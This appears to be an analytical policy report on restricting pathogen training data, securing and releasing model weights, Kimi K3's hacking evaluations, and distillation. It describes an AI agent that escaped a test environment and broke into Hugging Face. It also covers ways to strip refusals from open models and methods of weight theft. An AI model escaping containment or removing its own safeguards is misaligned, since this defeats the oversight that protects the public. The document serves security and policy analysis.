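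Black then worked with Righetti and Lukosiute to find out how much expertise the job takes. Lukosiute, an AI engineer with no background in biology, repeated the experiment over a weekend in March 2026 for about $760, using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The agent assembled the data from public sources, ran the training and never refused or asked what the work was for. However, the improvement on viruses outside the training set was not statistically significant, and Lukosiute had training code that another group had published in the meantime. Still, coding agents have improved a good deal since March, and a safeguard that relies on fine-tuning being difficult will not last long.

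Maiwald and colleagues had unfiltered models for comparison, so they could measure how much computing it took to undo the filter completely. Their largest model needed at most 2.4 × 10¹⁹ operations, which would cost less than $80 on rented computers. By the formula for training compute, that is under half a percent of what the original training took. Larger models needed more computing, and they think this could become an obstacle for models much larger than the ones they tested. The price would have to be far higher to stop anyone with a research budget.

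A developer's decision to leave data out therefore achieves little while the same data sit in a public archive. It also depends on each developer's goodwill. Righetti and colleagues cite a count by the research group Epoch AI in which fewer than 2.5% of biological model releases came with biosecurity tests, even though testing is a much smaller burden on a developer than giving up data. If safety rules are to control data, the archive has to restrict access to it.

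The experiments give some support for this. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, their model got worse mainly at those families, and the data on other families did not make up for the loss. Wei and colleagues found that fine-tuning Evo 2 on some viruses helped it with their close relatives but much less with distant ones. A model therefore seems to need data on a virus or its close relatives to do well on it. An archive would have to restrict whole groups of related viruses, because restricting one does little if data on its close relatives is public.

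### The Biosecurity Data Level proposal

*Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, *Science*, February 2026) proposes restricting access to a narrow set of data on pathogens. It builds on a call for data controls that more than 100 researchers had endorsed after a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting, where biologists agreed on precautions for early genetic engineering. Those researchers endorsed the general idea of data controls, not this particular scheme. A longer companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), sets out the details.

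A Biosecurity Data Level (BDL) is one of five tiers that set how tightly an archive should control a dataset. The name is modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales don't correspond, so data in BDL-4 need not come from a level 4 laboratory.

| Tier | Data | Access | Security added at this tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Everything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open | Optional monitoring |
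| BDL-1 | Sequences and protein structures of viruses that infect eukaryotes | Managed access | Logs of who took what, download limits, alerts for unusual behavior |
| BDL-2 | How viruses that could cause pandemics in animals behave, such as which species they can infect | Users with a verified identity | Hardware keys, hidden marks that identify a leaked copy |
| BDL-3 | How easily viruses from families likely to infect humans spread, how severe they are, and how they resist immunity or treatment | Users with an approved purpose | Secure research environment, decoy records |
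| BDL-4 | Variants of potential pandemic viruses that spread more easily, cause worse disease or evade immunity better than known natural strains | Users screened in advance | Facial recognition, fuller records of where the data came from |

BDL-1 covers roughly the data that Evo 2's developers left out of training. The higher tiers contain mostly functional data, on the theory that nobody can work out how a virus behaves in a living body from its genome alone.

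For BDL-3 and BDL-4, researchers would have to work in a trusted research environment. They would send a program to the data instead of downloading a copy, as they would from an ordinary archive. The program would run on guarded computers, and staff would check the results before releasing them. England's OpenSAFELY already does this for health records. Some of the other safeguards are less mature. Bloomfield and colleagues concede that hidden marks are hard to preserve when someone edits the data. They also suspect that it may be impossible to keep data durably hidden from the people computing on them.

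A new US body, the Pathogen Data Board, would write the rules. It would include experts in AI, biology, biosecurity, law and ethics, and be independent of the agencies that fund research. The scientist leading a project would classify the data before collecting any, ideally with a simple tool from the Board. An institutional or regional committee would then review the classification by a guaranteed deadline, and the Board would review the most worrying kinds of experiment itself.

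Researchers could appeal to an independent body if they disagreed with how a dataset was classified or were refused access to one, much as companies can appeal some decisions of the Environmental Protection Agency. This responds to complaints about the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main US funder of medical research. NIH committees decide who may use human genetic data, but they can take months to answer, and their decisions are difficult or impossible to challenge.

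The rules would also bind everyone, whereas American rules on risky biology have often covered only scientists with government grants, which leaves out much of the private sector. Existing law doesn't fill that gap. Judd (2026) points out in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* that the federal program for the most dangerous pathogens regulates physical possession of them but doesn't cover their genetic sequences, many of which are in GenBank, a public database that NIH runs.

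### Data that are already public

The proposal applies only to new data. This follows from the test of recall, since nobody can retrieve a file that laboratories worldwide have copied. The proposal would therefore not have prevented any of the four fine-tuning experiments, which all used sequences that would have stayed public.

The scheme's value therefore depends on whether the really dangerous abilities need data that don't exist yet. Bloomfield and colleagues assume that they do, but they call the tiers a set of hypotheses and say the scheme would need revision if models could learn enough from sequences alone. They also cite some evidence against their assumption. Several models predict how well a virus will do from sequences without functional data, and their example is work from September 2025 in which King and colleagues used genome models to design new bacteriophages. The National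 Academies' statement that no AI tool could design a virus from scratch is therefore out of date, at least for viruses that infect bacteria.

*Responsible AI in biotechnology* reports that some experts doubt that leaving out pathogen data does much to limit dangerous abilities, because biological design methods often rely on unrelated or widely available data. Righetti and colleagues suggest that a coding agent could also build a new dataset by collecting results now scattered through the appendices of published articles. No archive could stop that, because none of the articles would be restricted.

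Even so, Righetti and colleagues favor securing new datasets. They argue that coding agents are quickly making every other part of the work easy, which leaves data as one of the few things an attacker may still be unable to get. They are quite uncertain how much of a bottleneck data will be, and expect the answer to differ between biological problems. That seems right, and it is a reason to start with expensive functional datasets. A large set of laboratory measurements has few substitutes and few owners, whereas anyone with a sequencing machine can sequence another genome.

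Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* quotes Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, the senior author of the *Science* article, on the same uncertainty. Pannu argues that people have repeatedly failed to predict what AI would be able to do, so it is worth guarding against the worst case before anyone knows when it might arrive. This argument is stronger for data than for most things, because the data will already be out by the time there is proof of danger. But it would also justify restricting almost anything, so it matters a great deal that the upper tiers are narrow.

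### Can anyone pick out the dangerous data?

In 2025, the National Academies were skeptical of restricting biological training data. They thought it infeasible to identify in advance which data points to remove to prevent a harmful prediction, such as how to make a virus more severe, while still allowing a closely related useful one, such as whether a virus is harmless enough to carry a vaccine. This is because developers can't easily tell which features of the training data lead a model to a particular prediction. The alternative is to remove large swaths of data, which the National Academies expected to hinder research more than it helped security.

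The experiment by Maiwald and colleagues showed that a developer can remove viruses from the training data without harming a model's work on other proteins. But vaccine designers and attackers both want to know about viruses, and no filter in the study separated what one group needs from what the other needs. The BDL scheme is meant to avoid this problem by screening users as well as classifying data. Everyone with a legitimate purpose could still use the data, but Pannu told Axios that "we shouldn't be posting it anonymously on the internet."

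Somebody would still have to decide which dataset belongs in which tier. Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave little room for opinion, and they criticize existing US policy for relying on scientists to judge whether an experiment is "reasonably anticipated" to produce a more infectious pathogen. But their own definitions of BDL-1 to BDL-4 all begin with data "reasonably anticipated" to teach an AI system something. They leave most of the difficult work to the Board, which would have to turn these definitions into a list of virus families, types of data and quantities.

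The National Academies recommended watching the data instead. A model can't learn what nobody has measured, so the appearance of a large, good dataset is an early sign that a new ability is coming. They proposed an "if-then" strategy for the Defense Department and the government's AI safety institute. If researchers establish clear links between viral sequences and the severity of disease, for example, the government should test whether models can predict or design severity. Restrictions would come only after the tests gave a reason for them.

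Monitoring datasets burdens researchers much less than restricting access to them, and it doesn't rely on guesses about the future. But if a dataset is already public when tests reveal a danger, the government can no longer do much about it. An if-then strategy therefore works for data only if the owner withholds a worrying dataset until the tests are done. Under the BDL scheme, scientists would classify their data before collecting them, so the government would also know which datasets to monitor.

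### Outbreaks and other countries

Restrictions on virus data could do the most damage at the start of an epidemic. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a University of Virginia academic who favors the BDL proposal imagines that it had been in force in January 2020. Scientists openly shared the virus's first genome on January 10. Within weeks, laboratories worldwide were studying how the virus attached to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech chose their vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization called the outbreak a pandemic in March. Many of those early studies would probably have fallen into BDL-3 or BDL-4.

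The proposal allows for this. The *Science* article recommends expert panels that could provide for exceptions such as "lifting restrictions on relevant data during a disease outbreak." The companion paper is firmer, saying policymakers should remove BDL restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant and continuing outbreak. But in early January nobody knew how significant the outbreak was. A panel would have had to decide before that evidence was available, and it might not have met yet.

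An automatic trigger would be faster than a panel, but it has to act early enough to help. The WHO declared an international emergency on January 30, so a rule tied to that declaration would have left the restrictions in place for almost three weeks after the first genome appeared. The delay would have affected the functional studies rather than the genome, which would have been only BDL-1, where the controls are mostly logs and download limits. A better rule might lift the restrictions at the first report of an unexplained cluster of cases and let a panel put them back.

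However, every such exception is permanent, because data released during an outbreak stay public after it ends. By then, the data describe a virus known to be capable of causing a pandemic. In practice, the scheme would protect only knowledge about viruses that are not currently spreading. This still includes modified strains that exist only in laboratories, which are the main concern of BDL-4.

Sharing across borders is harder to fix. *Responsible AI in biotechnology* notes that the WHO considers sharing pathogen genomes crucial for detecting epidemics and tracking drug resistance. A restriction in one country also does little if a laboratory in another posts similar data. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their framework will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts something similar. They expect countries to cooperate because none gains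 from the spread of such abilities, and they point to the Human Genome Project as a precedent. But that project was an agreement to publish data, and an agreement to withhold data is harder to keep because a single country can break it for everybody. Fewer countries have to agree on functional data that only a few well-funded laboratories can produce.

### Who would carry the burden?

Most of the burden would fall on people who study dangerous viruses for good reasons, including vaccine developers. Large institutions could hire staff to deal with the rules, but a small laboratory might choose another subject. Bloomfield and colleagues want Congress to fund a shared research environment and user fees to cover some of its running costs. The environment would be expensive because training AI models takes much more computing than the statistical work that most existing environments handle.

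Academic promotion also rewards openness. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), by the same University of Virginia academic, reports that it took years to persuade promotion committees to give credit for open-source software, and that most would not yet see a controlled release as much of a contribution. The remark is about AI tools, but it also applies to datasets that only approved users can access. Unless funders and universities change what they reward, scientists will have a reason to put their data in the lowest tier they can justify.

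NIH's All of Us program, which collects health and genetic data from more than 750,000 volunteers, suggests that the paperwork can be manageable. It approves researchers instead of reviewing every request. Once a researcher's institution has signed an agreement and the researcher has taken a course and passed a test, they can start new projects without asking again. By December 2024, more than 1,000 institutions had signed. Judd recommends using the same system for all federal biological data, so that a scientist who now deals with ten or more databases would need approval only once.

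All of Us is a less encouraging precedent for AI training. The program lets researchers build a model inside its environment but not take it out, to avoid losing control of the data. The National Academies conclude that the program may not be a suitable example for the kinds of data that train biological models. Bloomfield and colleagues nevertheless want a similar ban on removing models trained on the most hazardous data. Such a ban seems hard to avoid, because anyone who took the weights out would also take much of the value of the restricted data. A vaccine laboratory could train its model in the secure environment but would have to use it there too, and the staff would have to guard the weights as carefully as the data.

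## What does controlling the weights achieve, before and after release?

A model's weights are worth guarding because they contain the results of its training. RAND (2024) built a security framework for AI companies around this point. Reproducing a leading model requires its data, its training methods and a great deal of computing power, and GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million to train. A thief who copies the weights pays only to run the model, which in 2024 cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens.

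RAND also considers weights easier to guard than the other artifacts. Developers take much of their training data from public sources, so they can't keep it to themselves. Many engineers need to know the architecture, and an engineer can memorize it and take it elsewhere. But hardly anyone needs to read the weight file, because staff can use the model through an interface that doesn't reveal the weights. The company can therefore keep the file in a few well-guarded places.

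The size of the weights makes them easier to protect, too. If a company let only one megabyte per second leave the servers that hold Kimi K3's 1.56 terabytes of weights, a thief would need 18 days to copy them. The same connection could carry about 250,000 tokens of text per second to customers. The thief could copy the configuration file, which contains the model's dimensions, in less than a hundredth of a second.

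### RAND's five security levels

RAND interviewed 32 experts, including national security officials and security staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing employees and breaking in with weapons. Attackers had already used the vast majority of these methods against real targets. RAND then divided attackers into five classes by skill and resources, and defined a security level (SL) to match each class.

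| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who attack at random | Multifactor login, regular software updates, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | Weights stored only on servers, encrypted transfers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Interfaces that make copying difficult, approval by several people for sensitive access |
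| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, encryption of weights even while chips are using them |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network for stored weights, eight independent layers of security |

SL3 is the first level that guards against a company's own employees, whom RAND calls one of the biggest risks to a system at SL2. Other people with access to the weights also pose a risk. Meta shared its first LLaMA model with approved researchers in early 2023, and within about a week someone posted the weights online.

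In 2024, nobody could reach SL5. RAND expected it to require new kinds of hardware and probably help from national security agencies. The experts mostly agreed about the lower levels but disagreed widely about the upper ones. Some thought SL3 measures would be enough against any attacker, and others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. They also disagreed about whether a company has to restrict access to the weights to a few dozen people, and about limits on outgoing data, which some considered extremely useful and others considered both ineffective and harmful to legitimate use.

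The framework doesn't specify which models need which level. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised in 2023 to match their security to the danger of their models, but according to RAND, such policies had not yet defined concrete security plans. The levels gave companies a common scale for those plans. Google DeepMind's safety framework of February 2025 uses them, recommending roughly SL2 for models that could give serious help with cyberattacks or weapons of mass destruction, and SL4 for a model that could fully automate AI research. In May 2025 Anthropic announced more than 100 security measures for Claude Opus 4, including limits on outgoing data. The company aimed to stop sophisticated criminals, but not the most capable states or insiders, which would put its target near SL3.

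Companies say little in public about how well they meet such targets, partly because describing their defenses in full would help attackers. Outsiders therefore can't say with much confidence which level a particular company has reached.

The attackers have also changed since 2024. *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*, a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, summarizes how an AI agent running on OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, the site where most developers publish open weights. The agent escaped from a test environment through a previously unknown software flaw, then carried out about 17,600 actions over four and a half days. RAND had warned that its estimates of what each class of attacker could do might change substantially. If a small criminal group can now rent skills that used to require a large team, a company that has kept its 2024 defenses is less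 secure than it was then.

### Releasing weights on purpose

None of this security matters once a developer publishes a model's weights. A company that runs a model on its own servers can watch for misuse, block dangerous requests, ban users, improve its safeguards when someone finds a way around them, and withdraw the model. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* explains that a developer permanently loses these options when it releases the weights, because anyone can keep a copy, pass it on and run it in private.

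Released weights spread quickly. On the day Moonshot AI published Kimi K3's weights, Willison found seven companies selling access to the model through one marketplace. Moonshot could have taken down the original download that evening, but it could not have recovered the copies. Export rules on weights also can't retrieve files that people abroad already have.

Only the safeguards in the model itself travel with the weights, and most of these are easy to remove. Fine-tuning can reverse refusal training, as it did with gpt-oss, but it isn't always necessary. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied 13 open models and found that refusal in each depended on a single pattern of internal activity. They could delete this pattern by editing the weights, with little other damage to the model. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro occasionally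 refused a hacking task, testers at AISI got past the refusal by asking again.

Removing safeguards matters more as open models improve. In AISI's tests, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well on short hacking tasks as closed models from four months earlier. On long simulated attacks, it matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier. For most of 2025, the gap between open and closed models had been six to ten months. AISI thinks of this gap as time to prepare, because defenders can use the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before the same abilities become available without safeguards.

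But a gap measured in months can mislead when progress is uneven. Two closed models released in April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability that AISI had seen, and it's unclear from the earlier trend how soon an open model will match them.

### The release of Kimi K3

Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, through its website and apps, and promised to release the weights by July 27. The company said K3 was still behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but ahead of the other models it had tested. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) warned that early benchmarks might overstate how reliable K3 was in ordinary use.

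The delay gave two government bodies time to test the hosted model before anyone could download it. AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, published their joint results on July 23. In one test, the model had to turn each of 41 flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser into a working attack, and the testers recorded how far it got. K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2, which had been the best open-weight model at hacking. But K3 never reached the most serious stage, where an attacker can run any code on the target. The strongest models reached that stage on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws.

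The other test simulated an attack on a company network of about 20 computers, a task that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. On average, K3 completed 17 of the 32 steps, GLM-5.2 completed 11, and the best American models completed 28.5. K3 finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts. NIST concludes that K3 can attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself if someone tells it to and gives it initial access. The simulation was easier than a real attack in some ways, since the network had no human defenders and the model was not penalized for setting off alarms.

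K3 succeeded in one of ten attempts, so its true success rate could be anywhere from under 1% to about 45%. However, attackers can try as often as they like. AISI puts the cost of one full attempt at this simulation at about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $85 with Claude Opus 4.6. If K3's costs are similar, a 10% success rate would do little to protect a badly defended company.

The institutes also found that K3's safeguards did not stop it from trying to develop exploits or attack networks. So for hacking, at least, publishing the weights removed few refusals, because the hosted model wasn't refusing in the first place. But by publishing them, Moonshot gave up its chance to monitor users and add better safeguards later.

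K3's low ranking is also less reassuring than it looks, because the testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full ability. The public versions have those safeguards on, so a criminal might well get more help from K3 than from a stronger closed model that often refuses.

Neither institute had any authority over a company in Beijing. Moonshot released the weights on July 27, as planned.

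The license terms are mainly commercial. Besides the separate agreement for large businesses that sell access to the model, *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* says that products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue must prominently display the name "Kimi K3". Companies can use the model internally without restriction, and building a chatbot or other feature into their own product doesn't count as selling access. Lv (2026), in *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, calls this a modified MIT license, after a very permissive software license. Moonshot used that name for its earlier terms, but Willison points out that the company dropped it for K3. Terms like these can deter a cloud provider that Moonshot could sue, but they won't deter someone already planning a crime.

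### Deciding what to release

If release is permanent, a developer needs a way to decide beforehand whether a model is safe enough. One common approach is to assess marginal risk, the risk a release adds beyond that already posed by closed models, other open models and ordinary tools such as search engines. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA) took this approach in July 2024 in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*. It found too little evidence to justify restricting open weights at the time, and recommended that the government keep collecting evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew.

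Marginal risk is the right thing to measure for a single release, since blocking a model prevents nothing if an equally dangerous one is already available. It works less well for a series of releases. K3 scored eight points higher than GLM-5.2 on the Chrome test and got six steps further in the simulated attack. The next developer can count K3 as already available and release a model that adds a little more risk. Every release could pass a marginal-risk test while the total risk kept rising, and no single developer would be responsible for most of it.

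The result also depends on what we compare the model with. K3 has no hacking ability beyond that of the best closed models, but it may add a good deal to the hacking ability people can get without going through someone else's safeguards.

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tested how dangerous a determined attacker could make it. Wallace and colleagues went beyond removing the model's refusals and tried to make it as good as possible at causing harm. They used reinforcement learning to train it on biology tasks related to creating a threat, with access to a web browser, and on hacking challenges in a coding environment. The resulting model still did worse than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "high" risk level in both subjects. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open models. These results contributed to OpenAI's decision to release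 the weights.

This seems a much better test than questioning the finished model, because it measures what people can do with the model they will receive. AISI and CAISI had only the hosted version of K3 when they published their assessment, so they couldn't fine-tune the weights this way. But the result depends on how hard the developer tries, and the developer usually wants to release the model. Results also go out of date. People can now fine-tune gpt-oss with methods that nobody had in August 2025 and connect it to better tools, and if any of these methods or tools makes it dangerous, OpenAI can't take it back.

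Moonshot AI stated its own rule for releasing weights when it announced K3.1 Pro in October 2026. Reuters quotes the company as aiming not to release weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability", so it filtered hacking material out of the later training. According to Maier's *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026), Moonshot compared the model with closed models that had been public for at least three months and said it was still behind them. The company wants such abilities to spread gradually. Maier takes this argument seriously but objects that the comparison relied on Moonshot's internal test, which outsiders couldn't check. TechNode's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (2026) reported the release on November 5.

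Moonshot's rule delays dangerous abilities but sets no upper limit on them, because it lets open models follow whenever closed ones improve. A delay of a few months helps against hacking because software companies can fix many flaws in that time, although plenty of customers will be slow to install the fixes. It would help much less against a new pathogen, because nobody can develop and distribute a vaccine in three months. The rule also treats a closed model with safeguards and an open model without them as equally available, so a closed company can make a dangerous open release acceptable under the rule by selling a stronger model.

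A fixed limit would avoid these problems. OpenAI's "high" risk level is one example, because the company can compare a model with it without considering what competitors have released. But it is hard to get anyone to respect such a limit after a competitor has published a more dangerous model, because the marginal risk argument then applies again and is difficult to answer.

### The case for openness

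People who worry about open weights mostly accept that they are useful. AISI lists several benefits. A hospital or government office can run an open model on its own machines without sending data to the developer, adapt it to a particular task, and rely on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also needs access to weights. The experiments that put viral data back into Evo 2 depended on this access too.

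Open models can also be much cheaper. On hacking tasks that both models solved every time, AISI estimates that DeepSeek's V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Claude Opus 4.5 $12.50. These are advertised prices, and AISI didn't use the developer's own service for the open models, so the real difference may be somewhat smaller.

According to Reuters, Moonshot AI argues that open weights help defenders by letting more organizations inspect their own software, including old systems that rarely get much attention. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, its staff used GLM-5.2 to decrypt the files that the attacking agent had left on public services, as *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)* reports. The same newsletter quotes Andrew Ng, the computer scientist who founded DeepLearning.AI, as saying that openness "casts sunlight on technology and ultimately makes it safer."

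Ng's argument seems strongest for hacking, where a defender can use the same skill as an attacker to find a flaw and fix it first. It is weaker where attack and defense take different work. A model that could help someone build a biological weapon would not be equally good at producing and distributing a vaccine, and few of the people who downloaded it could defend anyone else. Even with hacking, big companies can often get a closed model for defensive work. The defenders who gain most from open weights are those who can't afford a closed model, aren't allowed to send their data to an outside company, or live in a country where the developer doesn't sell access.

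Publishing weights can also make business sense. Scientific American reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions a few days after K3's launch because it had run out of computing capacity. Once the weights were public, other companies could serve the customers it had turned away. The price didn't immediately fall, since most of the seven early providers charged the same as Moonshot.

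CISS's *Beyond Kimi K3* (2026), from Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes that many people in the industry once expected almost all advanced AI models to be closed, but that more leading companies have begun to explore open weights. Dean W. Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, warned in a post after K3's launch that a world dominated by open-weight models could lead to "full AI communism" (quoted in Scientific American). Both sides have commercial interests. OpenAI, for example, earns its money largely from closed models.

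### Copying abilities without the weights

Even if a company keeps its weights perfectly secure, a competitor can copy some of the model's capabilities by distilling it. RAND included distillation among its 38 methods of attack. The experts it consulted agreed that nobody knew how well such AI-specific attacks worked. RAND's recommendations for SL3 include a limit on how much one account can use the model.

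The dispute became public in February 2026, when Anthropic accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude (*Detecting and preventing distillation attacks*, 2026). That averages fewer than 700 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could reach. A per-account limit strict enough to stop this would also affect many ordinary customers, so a company has to look for patterns across accounts.

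The next accusation came a few days before Moonshot released K3's weights, when Michael Kratsios, a White House official, claimed that the company had used large-scale distillation on Claude Fable 5, then Anthropic's most powerful model (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China’s Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Researchers replied that there was no evidence for this, and some pointed to K3's own technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*).

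In September, Anthropic made a different complaint, accusing Chinese labs of secretly passing their customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as their own, which exposed sensitive military and government data (Free Press Journal, *Anthropic Accuses Chinese Models Moonshot & DeepSeek Of Secretly Routing Claude Data*, 2026). That would be unauthorized resale, though a company doing it could also save the answers and train on them.

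Distillation is ordinary practice, and Anthropic calls it a legitimate way for a company to make smaller, cheaper versions of its own models. The Decoder reports that American supporters of open weights increasingly regard it as legitimate more generally. Anthropic objects to others distilling its models without permission, through false accounts and from countries where it doesn't offer Claude. These are good reasons for a company to complain, but they don't show that the copied model is dangerous. Safety depends more on how much ability a competitor can copy this way and whether any safeguards are copied too.

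When DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, it also reported fine-tuning a 32-billion-parameter open model on about 800,000 examples, most of them written by R1. The smaller model scored 72.6% on a mathematics competition, compared with 79.8% for R1. The same small model scored only 47.0% when DeepSeek trained it with reinforcement learning and no examples from R1. So training on a stronger model's outputs, known as distillation, can transfer most of a particular skill at low cost. But DeepSeek could train on R1's full written reasoning, while companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic hide much of their models' reasoning from customers.

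Distillation transfers general knowledge less well. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained small models on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters thought these models were about as good as ChatGPT. More careful tests showed that they had learned ChatGPT's style but closed little of the gap with it on tasks the examples didn't cover.

The scale of the February accusation is consistent with this. If each of the 16 million exchanges contained 1,000 tokens, the three companies obtained about 16 billion tokens in total. That is around 5% of the amount K2-Horizon's developers used for their final fine-tuning, and around 0.1% of Kimi K2's pre-training data. This data could be very valuable for teaching a model to use tools or plan a long task, but there is far too little of it to supply most of a model's knowledge.

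The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain K3's weak results on hacking. This is plausible, since a competitor can't train on answers that a closed model refuses to give. In one of Moonshot AI's in-house coding tests, 10% of the tasks triggered GPT-5.6 Sol's safeguards against hacking. If this explanation is right, a closed company's refusals also limit what others can copy from its model. But K3.1 Pro, released three months later and built on the same base model, scored more than twice as high on Moonshot's own hacking test after much more reinforcement learning. K3 may not have had enough of this training, so its weak scores are poor evidence that Moonshot copied anyone.

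Distillation is therefore a partial substitute for stealing weights, mainly for companies that already have a strong model and the computing power to train it further. A closed developer can make distillation harder by checking customers' identities, hiding the model's reasoning and watching for coordinated accounts. A criminal without a model of their own has little reason to distill a closed one when they can download K3.

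## Do unpublished training methods matter more than weights?

A company could guard its weights perfectly and still lose its lead if a competitor learned how it had trained them. In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that AI companies would need the strongest possible security for their algorithmic secrets, the techniques they keep confidential, years before they needed it for their weights.

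His reasoning was mostly about timing. A stolen copy of GPT-4 would soon be out of date, so its weights were not worth much to a foreign government. The weights that would matter belonged to future models that could do AI research by themselves. But companies were already developing the methods for building those models, and anyone who stole the methods in 2024 could still use them later.

The argument holds only if developers depend on new methods and competitors are slow to find those methods themselves. Aschenbrenner expected developers to need new methods because they would run out of fresh text to train on, and more computing power alone would then stop helping. He also thought American companies, which had mostly stopped publishing their advances, would be years ahead of foreign ones by default, and that keeping their secrets could be worth having 10 to 100 times as much computing power.

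Companies also have to be able to keep their training methods secret. Aschenbrenner described their security as terrible, with thousands of employees able to see important secrets and some of them gossiping at parties. But he thought the companies could fix this, since only dozens of people need to know in detail how a particular breakthrough works. Trading firms keep strategies secret even when an employee could explain them to a competitor in an hour.

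### How fast methods improve

Researchers usually measure progress in methods by how much training compute it takes to reach a fixed result. The best-known estimate, from Epoch AI, covers language models from 2012 to 2023 and puts the halving time at about eight months. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's report on protecting training methods, use the same figure. If it holds, a result that takes C₀ operations today will take

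C(t) = C₀ × 2^(−t/8)

operations after t months. A result that takes 10²⁶ operations now would take about 3.5 × 10²⁵ a year later and 1.25 × 10²⁵ after two years. Better methods are therefore worth nearly a threefold increase in computing power every year.

The halving time is quite uncertain. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, estimates it at 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3. After two years, the same result would take 2.5 × 10²⁴ operations at the fast end of that range and 3.1 × 10²⁵, about twelve times as many, at the slow end. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a different method and found somewhat faster progress than earlier work, though their estimate was broadly consistent with it.

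By the same formula, a secret method that divides the compute needed for a result by k puts its owner about 8 × log₂(k) months ahead of average progress. A tenfold saving would put its owner more than two years ahead. Attention Residuals, one of Kimi K3's published techniques, saved 20% of training compute in Moonshot AI's experiments, so k is 1.25 and the head start would be about 2.6 months. A thief who gets one small improvement therefore has to use it quickly, before competitors develop something as good. But a company that stole two years' worth of methods could achieve with 10²⁶ operations what would take 8 × 10²⁶ with its old methods.

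The same arithmetic is a problem for any rule that applies above a fixed amount of training compute, as some laws do. Suppose a threshold of 10²⁶ operations just covers a worrying model today. Two years later, a developer could match that model with an eighth of the compute and stay well under the threshold. Meanwhile, the largest training runs are growing about fivefold a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). If that continued, after two years a model at the threshold would use only a twenty-fifth of the largest model's compute. A fixed threshold therefore misses more and more of the abilities regulators meant to cover, and it also burdens a growing number of developers who are nowhere near the frontier.

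### Gains that appear only at large scale

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of computing someone saves by learning the latest methods depends heavily on how much computing they already have. An eight-month halving time, by contrast, suggests that this share is the same for everyone.

Researchers removed improvements from a small modern model, such as better ways of adjusting the weights, and measured how much more compute it then needed. Together, the improvements had reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of ten. Adding other papers' estimates for improvements the researchers hadn't tested brought the total to less than a factor of 100. But Epoch AI's estimate implies that methods became about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023.

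Most of the missing gain seems to come from methods that help more as training runs get larger. The main one is the transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. Gundlach and colleagues compared it with the LSTM, an older design that processes text one token after another. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. Extrapolating this trend to the training budgets of 2023 gives a factor of about 350. A better rule for balancing model size against the amount of training data adds a further factor of 3.7 at that scale. Measured on a logarithmic scale, these two changes account for 88% of the progress the researchers could explain.

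This is a long extrapolation, since their largest models had only 29 million parameters. It also leaves some of Epoch AI's estimate unexplained. Their reconstruction comes to a factor of 3,360, or about 2.1 per year, and at that rate the result that took 10²⁶ operations would still take 2.3 × 10²⁵ two years later. But if the general pattern is right, some of what looks like steady progress in methods is the effect of growing budgets and would slow down if budgets stopped growing.

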